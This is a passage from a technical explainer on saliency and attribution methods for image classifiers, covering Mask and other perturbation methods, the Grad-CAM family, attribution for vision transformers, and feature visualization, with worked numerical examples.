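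At each step, Mask's search uses backpropagation to compute the slope of the class score at the current, partly deleted image, and the chain rule to convert it into a slope for each mask value. The starting point can determine the result. In the two-pixel deletion game, a search from the intact image never moves, because the score is flat there and any deletion increases the penalty. A search that starts with m₁ + m₂ below 1 deletes both pixels for any λ below 1, even when λ is above 1/2 and deleting nothing would give a lower objective value.

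Mask uses input gradients to search, but its result measures the effect of a finite deletion, namely how much replacing a particular region with a particular filling lowers the class score. One run of the classifier can confirm that effect, but it can't rule out that replacing a smaller region would have the same effect.

### Artifacts and how Mask avoids them

The bare objective gives the mask far too much freedom, because every pixel has a separate value. Fong and Vedaldi show a mask that added structured swirls along the rim of a cup, and another that added sharp marks to the sky instead of deleting the pole it was supposed to remove. Both lowered the score, as the objective requires, but they did so like adversarial examples, by adding patterns that hardly ever occur in photographs. They therefore don't show how the classifier recognizes a cup or a pole. Constant colours and noise produce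 such patterns more easily than blur does, because they can create sharp contrasts.

Deletion is also more vulnerable to artifacts than preservation. Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018) observed this in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, particularly when they filled the gaps with the mean colour. They suspect that deletion is easier to optimize, because the search can lower the target's probability by raising that of any of the other 999 ImageNet classes, while preservation has to keep one particular class high.

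Mask has three safeguards against artifacts: a low-resolution mask, a penalty on total variation and random jitter. With these, the deletion objective becomes

min_m λ₁‖1 − m‖₁ + λ₂ Σ_u ‖∇m(u)‖_β^β + E_τ[f_c(Φ(x₀(· − τ); M))]

where M is the mask after enlargement to the size of the image. A 28 × 28 mask has 784 values to adjust, compared with 50,176 for one value per pixel. The total variation penalty, the middle term, charges for differences between neighbouring mask values and so favours compact regions with smooth edges. Jitter shifts the image and the mask relative to each other by a few pixels, so a pattern that works only in one exact position brings little benefit. The same restrictions make Mask less suitable for small objects, for which Fong and Vedaldi saw weak maps.

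In the standard settings, the search minimizes the softmax probability that GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, gives the target class. It removes parts of the image by blurring them. It takes 300 steps with Adam, a common form of gradient descent, at a learning rate of 0.1. The other settings are λ₁ = 10⁻⁴, λ₂ = 10⁻² and β = 3. The search enlarges the mask eightfold and smooths it, and the jitter is at most 3 pixels.

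The search begins with the smallest circular mask at the centre of the image that achieves 99% of the suppression from blurring the whole image. This avoids the problem in the two-pixel example. It also puts the initial mask where photographers tend to put the object, so the final mask may be well placed partly because of where it started.

### Experiments with Mask

Mask can reveal evidence that people don't expect. For a picture labelled "chocolate sauce", it covered the spoon instead of the jar full of sauce. Fong and Vedaldi then blurred each by hand and confirmed that the spoon mattered more. They also looked at some of the ImageNet pictures of chocolate sauce, which seemed to contain more spoons than jars. In another picture, a competing method highlighted the back bumper of a truck, but blurring the bumper raised the probability of the class from 0.717 to 0.850. Blurring a box chosen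 with the help of Mask greatly reduced the probability.

In a larger test, Fong and Vedaldi drew the tightest box around the highlighted part of each map and blurred the image inside it. Mask needed the smallest boxes on average to reduce the score by 80%, 90%, 95% or 99%. Mask was likely to have an advantage because the test measures something close to what it optimizes, on the same network and with the same filling. A second test partly addresses this concern. Fong and Vedaldi reduced the masks to simple shapes and applied them to 5,000 images with all three fillings. The score fell quickly with each filling, although the search for the masks had used only blur.

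They also used the maps to test whether an animal's eyes matter more to the classifier than its feet. In 3,558 images from 76 classes, the eyes were more important on average in every class, but the difference varied widely. Low map values mark important pixels, and the mean value at the feet was 3.82 times that at the eyes for tigers but only 1.07 times for bison.

In another experiment, a second classifier given only Mask's heatmaps distinguished normal images from adversarial ones with 93.6% accuracy. Applying the masks to the adversarial images restored the original prediction in 40.64% of 5,000 cases.

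Mask was less impressive at locating objects. Boxes drawn from its maps were wrong for 43% to 44% of ImageNet images, depending on how they were drawn, compared with about 48% for Grad-CAM. But on COCO photographs, the peak of its map fell on the right object only 37.5% of the time, compared with 41.1% for Grad-CAM and 44.5% for occlusion. Fong and Vedaldi had not expected Mask to do especially well, because the smallest region that matters to the classifier may be part of the object or something beside it.

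### Fixing the area in advance

Mask's penalties create a problem of interpretation. Its objective adds together a class score, an area and a measure of smoothness, which have no common unit. Different values of λ₁ and λ₂ give different masks, with no clear way to choose between them. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, therefore set the area first and search only for the mask that gives the highest score:

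m_a = argmax f(m ⊗ x), over smooth masks that keep a fraction a of the image

Here m ⊗ x is the image with everything outside the mask blurred. They repeat the search for several areas and report the smallest one that reaches a chosen score f₀, usually that of the intact image:

a* = min{a : f(m_a ⊗ x) ≥ f₀}

To enforce the area, the method sorts the mask values and penalizes differences from a list with the required numbers of zeros and ones. This also pushes the mask values towards 0 and 1. To keep the mask smooth, each cell of a small grid spreads into a disc with soft edges, and each pixel takes approximately the largest value among the discs that cover it. Ordinary smoothing would average the values and leave much of the mask half transparent. The standard version uses the preservation game with logits and takes 1,600 steps for each of six areas, from 5% to 80% of the image.

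The resulting masks show the order in which evidence accumulates, such as a dog's nose before the rest of its head. For 98.45% of ImageNet validation images, the score never fell as the area grew towards a*. Part of an image can score higher than the whole, as about 15% of one porcupine photograph did.

If the search finds the best mask for each area, no mask smaller than the result reaches f₀. Gradient methods cannot guarantee this for a deep network. Even for a fixed area, the best mask may not be unique. In the two-pixel example, keeping half the image gives the full score whichever pixel remains.

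Fong and colleagues also apply the method inside the network, where the mask switches off whole channels instead of image regions. In one example from GoogLeNet, 25 of the 528 channels in a middle layer were enough to match the original class score. Feature visualization can then synthesize images that suggest what those 25 channels respond to.

### Networks that predict the mask

Optimizing a new mask for every image is slow. Dabkowski and Gal (2017) instead trained a second network, a masker, to produce the mask in one pass. Phang, Park and Geras (2020), in *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability*, put many such methods into one formula:

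λ_out L_out(F(x ⊙ (1 − m))) + λ_in L_in(F(x ⊙ m)) + R(m)

The first term makes the classifier fail on what lies outside the mask, the second makes it succeed on what lies inside, and R penalizes large or ragged masks. Using both terms worked better than using either alone. Training the classifier on masked images alongside the masker produced the best maps. But Phang and colleagues warn that such a masker selects regions that could help any classifier, so it may not explain a particular one. They mainly measured how well the masks located objects, and a masker can score well on this by learning what objects look like.

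In *What You See is What You Classify*, Stalder, Perraudin and colleagues (2022) train a masker to produce a separate mask for every class, keeping the classifier fixed. On photographs that contained a cat, VGG-16 gave "cat" an average probability of 72.8%. That fell to 60.6% when only the masker's cat region was visible and to 6.3% when only its dog region was. With Grad-CAM's regions, the averages were 43.7% and 9.0%. The masks for "train" sometimes included railway tracks, which probably reflects what the classifier had learned, since most training pictures of trains show tracks. However, the masker learns from the true labels rather than the classifier's predictions, and Stalder and colleagues found some combinations of masker and classifier harder to train than others.

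*Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) presents the newest masker, which learns directly from deletion and insertion scores. These scores track the class probability as the highest-ranked pixels are removed from the image or added to a blank one. Ranking normally blocks gradients, because a tiny change in a pixel's value either leaves the order unchanged or changes it abruptly, so the method uses a smooth approximation of the ranking during training. It also ranks grid cells instead of single pixels, varies the grid size and penalizes isolated peaks, for much the same reasons that Mask uses a coarse, smooth mask.

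The trained masker takes 0.016 seconds per image for ViT-B/16, compared with 13.6 seconds for a method that optimizes the same kind of score separately for each image. Three optional steps of further training on the test image improve the map but raise the time to 0.55 seconds. Schinagl and colleagues report strong deletion and insertion results, as expected from a masker trained on those scores. They say other tests support the improvement. Each new classifier needs its own masker, and the scores still depend on what replaces the deleted pixels.

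### Altered images and the choice of filling

The main objection to all these methods is that a classifier is not trained on images with pieces missing, so its score may fall because the picture looks strange, even if the missing piece was irrelevant. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out 16 × 16-pixel patches of ImageNet photographs and found that a ResNet-50 began to predict classes such as "maze" and "crossword puzzle", apparently because it was classifying the pattern of black squares. Once a quarter of the image was black, most predictions had little to do with the photograph. Predictions changed quickly even when the least important patches were blacked out first. Other fillings and other patch sizes and shapes gave similar results.

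This undermines the explanations. Jain and colleagues made LIME maps of the ResNet using eight different fill colours. Maps of the same image made with different colours agreed on the most important patches barely more often than random maps did. Blacking out LIME's highest-ranked patches also changed the prediction about as fast as blacking out random patches.

*Information-Theoretic Visual Explanation for Black-Box Classifiers* (Yi, Kim and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of how a removal map can go wrong. VGG-19 recognized a ptarmigan, a kind of grouse, with a probability of 0.44. Replacing part of the bird with random noise reduced this to 0.19, but replacing part of the background reduced it to 0.16, so a removal map would rank the background above the bird. Yi and colleagues add that a classifier processes a grey pixel as the colour grey, not as missing information. Petsiuk, Das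 and Saenko warn that shape can also mislead, since an oval piece of a photograph on a plain background may look like a balloon.

Some fillings are more harmful than others. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) compared eleven and found that they differed widely in how far they took images from normal data. A ResNet even classified some of the fillings with high confidence when they were shown on their own.

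The objection weakens the inference from "blurring this region lowers the score" to "the classifier used this region in the original photograph". It also weakens Mask's test with three fillings, because noise or a flat colour can lower the score almost anywhere. It doesn't affect Mask's literal claim that blurring the region lowers the score, since that claim doesn't depend on why the score drops.

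Fong and Vedaldi blur the region they want to remove, which adds no sharp edges and looks more like something a camera might produce. But Petsiuk, Das and Saenko found that blurring a small region often has little effect, because a good classifier can use the surroundings and the remaining coarse detail. Blurring a large region still produces an unnatural picture, and Chang, Creager and colleagues found more artifacts with blur than with realistic fillings. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) shows that random masks can change the prediction even when they preserve most of an image's content, whether they blur or delete the rest.

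With a vision transformer, a tester can leave out the tokens for the deleted region instead of filling it. Jain, Salman and colleagues found that a small transformer tested this way usually kept its original prediction or chose a related class, and that its LIME maps did better than random ones. The maps no longer depend on a fill colour, but this method is not available for convolutional networks. Training convolutional networks on images with missing patches greatly reduced the problem with filling in the same study, but the explanation then describes the retrained network, not the original.

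### Realistic fillings and their limits

Another response is to fill the gap with something plausible. Chang and colleagues use a generative model, which completes the image from the parts that remain. Their method, FIDO, uses the same games as Mask but learns a probability for each pixel instead of a single mask. It tries many random masks and fills their gaps, which takes about a minute per image. With the strongest filler, less of the map fell outside the box around the object than with blur, noise or the mean colour. In a removal test on 1,533 images, FIDO also had to remove fewer pixels than Mask to lower the score by a given amount. That test used FIDO's own filler, which may have favoured it, but versions of FIDO with two other context-based fillers also beat the versions with simple fillers.

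A removed patch could plausibly be filled in many ways, so Yi and colleagues average the prediction over several samples from a model that generates 8 × 8 patches to suit their surroundings. With this method, changing the background of the ptarmigan picture had little effect, and the map highlighted the bird.

With realistic filling, however, a region scores highly only if it is both relevant to the class and hard to predict from its surroundings, as Yi and colleagues explain. If the filler can reconstruct a dog's eye from the rest of the face, the classifier's score for "dog" barely changes, even if the classifier relies on eyes.

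The filler can also hide differences between explanations. In an example from *Back to the Baseline*, one attribution method picked pixels at random and another picked them in a structured way. A diffusion model, a powerful image generator, rebuilt much the same picture from both, so the two methods got identical deletion scores. The scores depended on both the generator and the classifier, whose effects are hard to separate. More realistic filler does not always improve the map, either. When Phang and colleagues added two generative fillers to a masker for a fixed classifier, its localization error rose from 36.1% to more than 39%.

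The right filling for a removed region also depends on what the image shows. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) studies flood detection from radar images, where calm water usually appears dark. A black patch can look like a flood, so covering dry land with black may add evidence for the class that the map is meant to explain.

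## Grad-CAM and other methods that weight internal feature maps

Removal methods give the classifier altered pictures, so their maps depend partly on the filling. Class activation mapping (CAM) leaves the photograph alone and builds a map from activations that the network computes anyway. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, developed it for networks that end in global average pooling and a single linear layer. Let Aᵏ be the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, Z the number of cells in each map, and w_kc the weight from channel k to class c. Leaving out the bias, the logit is

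S_c = Σ_k w_kc (1/Z) Σ_ij Aᵏ_ij

Changing the order of the sums gives

S_c = (1/Z) Σ_ij M_ij, where M_ij = Σ_k w_kc Aᵏ_ij

The grid M is the CAM map. Its average is the class logit, so each cell adds exactly its value divided by Z, the number of cells, to that logit. In one photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" highlighted the round upper part and the map for "palace" highlighted the flat part below it.

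However, the logits are partly arbitrary. Kim, Choe and colleagues (2021) point out in *Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution* that adding the same constant to every class's map leaves the probabilities unchanged but can alter the heatmap. More generally, adding a number v_k to channel k's weight for every class shifts all the logits by the same amount, so softmax returns the same probabilities, but every class's map gains the pattern Σ_k v_k Aᵏ. This pattern cancels when we subtract one class's map from another's, so the predictions determine the difference between the maps for "husky" and "shih-tzu" but not the map for "husky" alone.

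### Grad-CAM step by step

To use CAM on networks such as VGG, Zhou and colleagues had to replace the fully connected layers and train the networks further, which usually cost 1 to 2 percentage points of accuracy. Selvaraju and colleagues avoided this by using averaged gradients in place of the final layer's weights. Grad-CAM has five steps:

1. Run the image through the network and store the feature maps Aᵏ of a chosen convolutional layer, usually the last.
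2. Backpropagate from the logit S_c to that layer, which gives a derivative for every cell of every channel.
3. Average the derivatives over each channel: α_k = (1/Z) Σ_ij ∂S_c/∂Aᵏ_ij.
4. Add up the weighted feature maps and set negative values to zero: L = ReLU(Σ_k α_k Aᵏ).
5. Enlarge L to the size of the image by bilinear interpolation and display it as a heatmap.

If the network ends in global average pooling and one linear layer, the derivative is w_kc/Z in every cell, so its average is also w_kc/Z. Before the ReLU, the Grad-CAM map is therefore the CAM map divided by Z. Rescaling the map for display removes this constant factor. ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets end this way, so Grad-CAM at their last convolutional layer needs no backward pass, because the weights are the same for every image and can be read from the final layer. The weights depend on the image only with other heads,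 such as VGG's, or at earlier layers.

Z times α_k is the rate at which the logit would rise if every cell of channel k rose by the same small amount. A Grad-CAM map therefore shows where the channels that raise the class logit on average are active. It explains only the layers after the chosen one and has that layer's resolution, 7 × 7 for ResNet-50 and 14 × 14 for VGG-16. Interpolation smooths the coarse grid but adds no information.

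Selvaraju and colleagues included the ReLU because negative cells probably belong to other classes. Without it, the predicted class or the box drawn from the map was wrong for 75.0% of ImageNet pictures, compared with 59.7% with it. They also propose reversing the sign of the gradients to make a counterfactual map, which shows the regions that count against a class. These are the regions that the ReLU removes from the original map.

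Rescaling also removes information. Kim and colleagues describe two common methods. One sets negative values to zero and divides by the maximum, so −2, 0 and 4 become 0, 0 and 1. The other subtracts the minimum and divides by the range, which gives 0, 1/3 and 1. Neither keeps the size of the class score. Selvaraju and colleagues altered a picture of a dog and a cat imperceptibly so that VGG-16 labelled it "airliner" and gave "boxer" a probability of about 10⁻²⁰. Grad-CAM for "boxer" still highlighted the dog. They present this as robustness, but it also means a bright region can appear for a class to which the network assigns almost no probability.

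Guided Grad-CAM, from the same paper, adds finer detail by multiplying the enlarged map by a guided backpropagation picture. The result can show a tiger cat's stripes as well as its position. But the detail comes from guided backpropagation, which partly reconstructs the input image regardless of which class is being explained.

### What the average hides

A single 2 × 2 feature map shows the drawback of averaging. Suppose its activation is 2 at the top left and bottom right and 0 elsewhere, and the class score equals the top-left activation.

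| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Gradient of the score | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM (average gradient 1/4, times activation) | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| HiResCAM (gradient times activation in each cell) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Grad-CAM lights both corners equally, although the bottom right has no effect on the score. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, remove the averaging step and multiply gradient and activation cell by cell before adding up the channels:

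Σ_k (∂S_c/∂Aᵏ) ⊙ Aᵏ

Averaging the gradients can also remove evidence from the map. If the score is the top-left activation minus the top-right one, the two gradients are 1 and −1 and their average is 0. The Grad-CAM map is then blank even though the score is 2, while HiResCAM again gives 2 to the top left.

The problem arises whenever one weight multiplies a whole feature map, because the weight can rescale the map or reverse its sign but cannot change the ratio between two cells. *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau, 2024) finds that Grad-CAM++, XGrad-CAM, Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM share this restriction, and demonstrates its effects on a network that cannot use the bottom of the image. A network with pooling followed by one linear layer avoids the problem at its last convolutional layer, because pooling gives every cell equal weight.

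Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM shows each cell's exact contribution when the last convolutional layer feeds directly into one fully connected layer. The gradient is then the layer's weight for that cell, and the values add up to the logit minus the bias. The guarantee does not hold if the head has more layers. HiResCAM is gradient times input, applied to feature maps instead of pixels, so it has the same problem with saturation.

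Integrated Gradients can address this. *Axiomatic Explanations for Visual Search, Retrieval, and Similarity Learning* (2021) applies it to the feature maps, so a cell that doesn't affect the head's output gets no credit. *Integrated Grad-CAM* (2021) instead averages Grad-CAM maps over a series of images between a baseline and the photograph. This helps with saturation, but the method still averages each gradient over space.

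To see how much the averaging matters, Draelos and Carin trained versions of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 with no pooling before the final layer. Grad-CAM's maps differed from the true contributions for every class of object, but they matched the objects' outlines slightly better than HiResCAM's did. The overlap (the area shared by map and object, divided by the total area they cover) was 31.8% for Grad-CAM and 29.1% for HiResCAM on the ResNet, and 29.4% and 28.9% on the DenseNet. Crowd workers also tended to find Grad-CAM's highlights bigger, smoother and more focused on the object. For dogs, 71% of judgements rated the Grad-CAM highlight as bigger, and 14% the HiResCAM one. Spreading importance over all the cells where a channel is active can fill in an object, so a map may localize better because it departs from the network's calculation.

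The same spreading can do harm. In examples from chest CT scans, Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and body wall for lung abnormalities, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs. A doctor who saw only the Grad-CAM maps might have rejected the network because it seemed to rely on the wrong organ.

### Other ways to set the weights

Several variants keep the weighted sum Σ_k α_k Aᵏ and change how they calculate α_k. Grad-CAM++ uses only positive gradients and gives each cell its own coefficient, which it computes from higher derivatives:

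α_k = Σ_ij a_ij ReLU(∂S_c/∂Aᵏ_ij)

According to the survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Biomedical Image Analysis* (2025), this improves precision when an image contains several objects or fine detail. Smooth Grad-CAM++ averages the resulting maps over noisy copies of the image, as SmoothGrad does with gradients.

XGrad-CAM weights each cell's gradient by the cell's share of the channel's total activation:

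α_k = Σ_ij (Aᵏ_ij / Σ_mn Aᵏ_mn) ∂S_c/∂Aᵏ_ij

*Axiom-based Grad-CAM* (2020) chooses these weights to satisfy two axioms as closely as possible: a channel's part of the map should equal the drop in score when that channel is removed, and the whole map should add up to the score. In the 2 × 2 example, the weight is 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0 = 1/2, so each lit corner gets 1. The map now adds up to the score of 2, but half of that total is still in the wrong corner.

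Like HiResCAM, LayerCAM works cell by cell, but it first sets negative gradients to zero. If one channel contributes 3 to the score in a cell and another contributes −2, HiResCAM gives the cell a net value of 1, while LayerCAM gives it 3. *On Thin Ice* (2025), a study of wildlife monitoring, used these two methods instead of Grad-CAM for aerial images, in which the animals are often small, faint or partly hidden.

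Ablation-CAM (Desai and Ramaswamy, 2020) doesn't use gradients. It switches off one channel at a time and measures the drop in the class score. Dividing this drop by the channel's total activation gives 2/4 = 1/2 in the 2 × 2 example, the same weight as XGrad-CAM. With this normalization, Ablation-CAM, XGrad-CAM and Grad-CAM coincide at the last convolutional layer of a pooled network with one linear layer. The supplement to *Ablation-CAM* accordingly reports almost the same performance for Ablation-CAM and Grad-CAM on ResNet-50. The choice between them matters mainly for networks with more complicated heads.

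*Score-CAM* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) weights feature maps by altering the picture instead of using gradients. It enlarges each feature map to the size of the image, rescales it to run from 0 to 1 and multiplies the photograph by it. The class score of the masked photograph, compared with that of a baseline image, determines the channel's weight. Wang and colleagues object to gradient weights because a channel with a high weight may contribute little by itself. In one picture, the feature map with the largest of three Grad-CAM weights covered an animal's head, but it raised the class score least when only the region it highlighted remained visible. Score-CAM needs one run of the classifier per channel, or 512 runs for the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, and, like other methods that alter the picture, it has the problem that masked images look unnatural.

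On 2,000 ImageNet pictures, Wang and colleagues kept only the half of each picture with the highest values in a map. The class probability fell by an average of 31.5% with Score-CAM, 47.0% with RISE, 47.8% with Grad-CAM and 63.5% with Mask. The test favours Score-CAM because Score-CAM also sets its weights by multiplying the picture by a map. It may be unfair to Mask, which is usually optimized for the deletion game, while this test resembles the preservation game.

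*An Open API Architecture to Discover the Trustworthy Explanation of Cloud AI* (2024) describes Eigen-CAM as taking the first principal component of the activations, the single pattern that accounts for the most variation across the cells. The method uses neither gradients nor perturbations. It also doesn't use the class, so "dog" and "cat" get the same map. Eigen-CAM can show where a layer is most active, but strong activity need not affect the score, as in the example of the car with the highly active lettering detector.

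| Method | Source of the weights | Importance of top left and bottom right in the 2 × 2 example |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Average gradient | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Grad-CAM++ | Weighted positive gradients | Equal |
| XGrad-CAM | Gradients weighted by activation | 1 and 1 |
| Ablation-CAM | Drop in score without the channel | 1 and 1 |
| Score-CAM | Score of the masked photograph | Equal |
| Eigen-CAM | Main pattern of activation | Equal |
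| LayerCAM | Positive gradient in each cell | 2 and 0 |
| HiResCAM | Gradient in each cell | 2 and 0 |

### Why the layer matters

Applying Grad-CAM to the input shows why it works poorly at early layers. The input has three channels, red, green and blue, so the method averages the gradient over each channel and uses the averages as weights to sum the channels. Apart from the ReLU, the result is a greyscale version of the photograph. Early convolutional layers have a milder form of the same problem. An edge detector's activation may raise the class score at a dog's ear and lower it along a fence, but Grad-CAM gives it the same weight in both places.

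Selvaraju and colleagues found that in VGG-16 and AlexNet, Grad-CAM maps for "tiger cat" located the animal progressively worse at shallower layers. In a 200-layer ResNet, the maps changed little between neighbouring layers but deteriorated sharply across a layer that shrinks the feature maps.

The last layer is not always the best choice, because its grid may be too coarse. Zhou and colleagues removed some of GoogLeNet's late layers and added a new convolutional layer, which enlarged the final grid from 7 × 7 to 14 × 14. This raised the classification error from 31.9% to 35.0%, but lowered the localization error with five guesses per picture from 49.3% to 43.0%.

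*LayerCAM*, by Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, aims for finer maps without changing the network. It multiplies feature maps by their gradients cell by cell, which makes maps from early layers usable, and combines these detailed maps with coarse ones from late layers. However, the gradients at early layers can be noisy. *Relevance-CAM* (2021) attributes this noise to shattered gradients and takes its weights from layer-wise relevance propagation instead.

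### Adapting the method to vision transformers

Grad-CAM can also be applied to a vision transformer, which has no convolutional feature maps, by using its patch tokens instead. With patches of 16 × 16 pixels, a 224 × 224 image produces 196 patch tokens, which can be arranged back into a 14 × 14 grid. Each component of the token vectors then acts as a channel.

Grad-CAM produces a blank map on many vision transformers if the user applies it after the last block. These models classify the image from a separate class token, which collects information from the patches through attention. After the last block, the patch tokens no longer influence the logit, so their gradients are zero. The user has to choose an earlier point, before the class token last attends to the patches. Transformers that average their patch tokens before classifying don't have this problem.

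Other methods use the attention weights directly. Su and Luo (2026), in *What Helps—and What Hurts*, introduce BiCAM, which traces how each patch feeds the class token. In each attention head, the class token receives o = Σ_j a_j v_j, where a_j is the attention weight for token j and v_j is the information taken from it. With g = ∂S_c/∂o, BiCAM gives patch j the score

a_j (v_j · g)

BiCAM adds these scores over the heads and several blocks, then arranges them in a grid. In each head, the token scores add up to o · g, so they are again gradient times activation, divided among the patches. BiCAM has no ReLU, so it keeps negative evidence. In a picture of an elephant and a zebra, the map for "tusker" was positive on the elephant and negative on the zebra, and the map for "zebra" was the reverse. Su and Luo caution that a negative value describes the effect of a tiny change, not what would happen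 if the object were absent.

BiCAM also softens the attention weights by dividing the softmax inputs by a temperature of 2. The network itself does not do this, and it can change whether the total evidence is positive or negative. Suppose two patches have attention weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and v · g is 1 for the first and −3 for the second. Their scores are 0.8 and −0.6, which add up to 0.2. At a temperature of 2, the attention weights become 2/3 and 1/3, so the scores become about 0.67 and −1, which add up to about −0.33.

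Su and Luo tested how many of the 12 blocks in ViT-B/16 to include, using photographs from PASCAL VOC. They measured overlap with the object and removed patches in order of importance. The removal score is higher when removing high-ranked patches lowers accuracy quickly and removing low-ranked ones lowers it slowly.

| Blocks included | Overlap with object | Removal score |
|---|---|---|
| All 12 | 0.284 | 0.475 |
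| Last 8 | 0.370 | 0.463 |
| Last 4 | 0.209 | 0.457 |
| Last 1 | 0.149 | 0.350 |

Su and Luo chose the last eight blocks, arguing that early blocks add noise. These give the best overlap with the object, but including all twelve gives a slightly better removal score. Temperature involves a sharper trade-off, since raising it from 2 to 3 improved the removal score from 0.463 to 0.490 but cut the overlap from 0.370 to 0.206. The published settings therefore favour maps that fall on the object over maps that best predict the effect of removing patches.

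## Feature visualization: images made to excite a chosen unit

Attribution maps show which parts of an image a network relies on. To help show what the network detects in those parts, Fel uses feature visualization, which searches for an image that makes a chosen unit respond strongly.

### Activation maximization

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, introduced the basic method under the name activation maximization. They keep the network's weights fixed and look for the input of a given size ρ that maximizes the activation h(x) of one unit:

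x* = argmax h(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

The search starts from random pixel values. At each step, it moves the pixels slightly along the gradient of the unit's activation, then rescales them so that their norm matches the average norm of the training images. Without this rescaling, the search could raise the activation of a linear unit forever just by increasing the contrast. The search stops when the activation hardly rises any more.

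For a linear unit, h(x) = w·x + b, the solution is x* = ρw/‖w‖. This is the unit's gradient, w, up to scale, as in Simonyan and colleagues' version with a size penalty. In a deeper layer, the gradient changes from step to step, so the finished image depends on the gradients at a series of synthetic images. None of these gradients has to resemble the gradient at a photograph.

Erhan and colleagues tested the method on small networks that had learned from handwritten digits or patches of natural images. Nine random starts for the same unit usually led to much the same pattern. This surprised them because a unit in the third layer could easily have many local maxima. Each image also tended to excite its own unit much more than other units. If different starts produce different images, Erhan and colleagues suggest averaging them, keeping the one with the highest activation or displaying them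 all.

### A unit with two preferred patterns

The choice between keeping one image and displaying them all matters for a unit that responds to either of two patterns:

h(x) = max(w₁·x, w₂·x), with w₁ = (3, 0), w₂ = (0, 2) and ‖x‖ = 1

| Input | Activation | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the best input | 3 | (3, 0) |
| (0, 1), a photograph | 2 | (0, 2) |

The input that excites the unit most points along w₁, the weight vector with the larger norm, and has no component along w₂. Yet the photograph excites the unit to two thirds of its maximum entirely through w₂. Someone comparing the two images would see nothing in common and might conclude that the unit does not respond to the photograph. The gradient at the photograph correctly gives w₂, the pattern that excites the unit there.

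Repeating the search helps only if we keep all the results. The input (0, 1) is a local maximum, and with small steps half of all starting directions lead there. If we keep only the image with the highest activation, we discard w₂.

*Feature Visualization* describes a unit in GoogLeNet that responds to cat faces, fox faces and car bodies. A synthetic image of a cat would poorly explain why that unit activates on a photograph of a car.

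Even an image with the right subject can show an extreme version of that subject. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, applied the method to a model that predicts brain activity, where neuroscience suggests what each region should prefer. As expected, the synthetic images grew larger in scale and more complex from visual area V1 to V4. But images made for the face area produced about four times the predicted response of a natural photograph of a face. Bladon and Bent call them adversarial "super-stimuli" rather than typical examples. The method finds a strong stimulus for a unit, but the unit may have responded to something weaker or quite different in a particular photograph.

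### Why the search produces noise

On a modern image classifier, plain gradient ascent produces a picture full of fine, meaningless texture that strongly excites the unit. This is partly because striding and pooling leave a checkerboard pattern in the gradient, which can build up as the search adds hundreds of gradients together.

Feature visualization also tends to produce noise because images have so many pixels. Suppose a linear unit gives each of the 150,528 input values a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, and pixel values run from 0 to 1. Changing every value by 0.01 in the direction of its weight is almost invisible, but it raises the activation by 150,528 × 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 15. Redrawing a patch of 10 × 10 pixels, which contains 300 values, raises it by at most 300 × 0.01 = 3. Adversarial examples also rely on many small changes adding up to a large change in activation.

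Most methods therefore add a regularizer R, which penalizes unnatural images:

x* = argmax h(x) − λR(x)

Feature visualization can remove noise by penalizing total variation, as Mask does to keep its masks smooth, or by blurring the image after every step. Both methods also weaken real edges, so the image for a unit that detects fine stripes may be misleadingly soft.

### The standard procedure

The procedure in *Feature Visualization* became the usual starting point for later work:

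1. Choose an objective, such as a neuron at one position, a channel summed over all positions, or a class logit.
2. Start from random noise, described by the strengths of waves of different frequencies (its Fourier coefficients) instead of by pixels.
3. Pad the image, shift it by up to 16 pixels, rescale it by up to 5%, rotate it by up to 5 degrees, shift it again by up to 8 pixels and crop the padding.
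4. Run the network and backpropagate from the objective to the Fourier coefficients.
5. Update the coefficients with Adam at a learning rate of 0.05, and repeat from step 3 for 2,560 steps in total.

The random transformations in step 3 suppress artifacts in the same way as the jitter in Mask.

The Fourier description changes how the search moves through the space of images. We can write the image as x = F⁻¹(s ⊙ z), where F⁻¹ turns Fourier coefficients into pixels, z holds the numbers the search adjusts, and s gives low frequencies a larger scale. The chain rule multiplies the gradient for each coefficient by its scale, and converting the step back into an image multiplies it by the scale again. As a result, with plain gradient ascent, a frequency with a scale of 10 changes 100 times as fast as one with a scale of 1, and broad shapes form before fine texture. The procedure also separates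 colours that usually vary together in photographs.

In principle this does not change which image is best, because every image can still be produced and the objective is the same. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* lists easier optimization as one of four reasons why the result can change anyway. A search that stops after 2,560 steps has usually not converged, and a search that follows a different path can also end at a different local maximum. *Feature Visualization* does not settle whether the Fourier description only speeds up the search or also acts as a regularizer.

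To find more than one preferred pattern, the procedure can produce several images at once and reward them for being different. For each image a, it computes a matrix G_a that records which channels of a layer are active together, and adds the diversity term

C = −Σ_a Σ_{b≠a} cos(G_a, G_b)

where cos is the cosine similarity between the matrices. For one GoogLeNet unit, this revealed several kinds of ball where a single search had shown only one. In the two-pattern example, a strong enough diversity term would move one image from w₁ to w₂, at a cost of 1 in activation. But the pressure to differ can also add irrelevant details, such as stray eyes, so a new element in one of the pictures isn't necessarily something the unit detects.

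### More natural pictures

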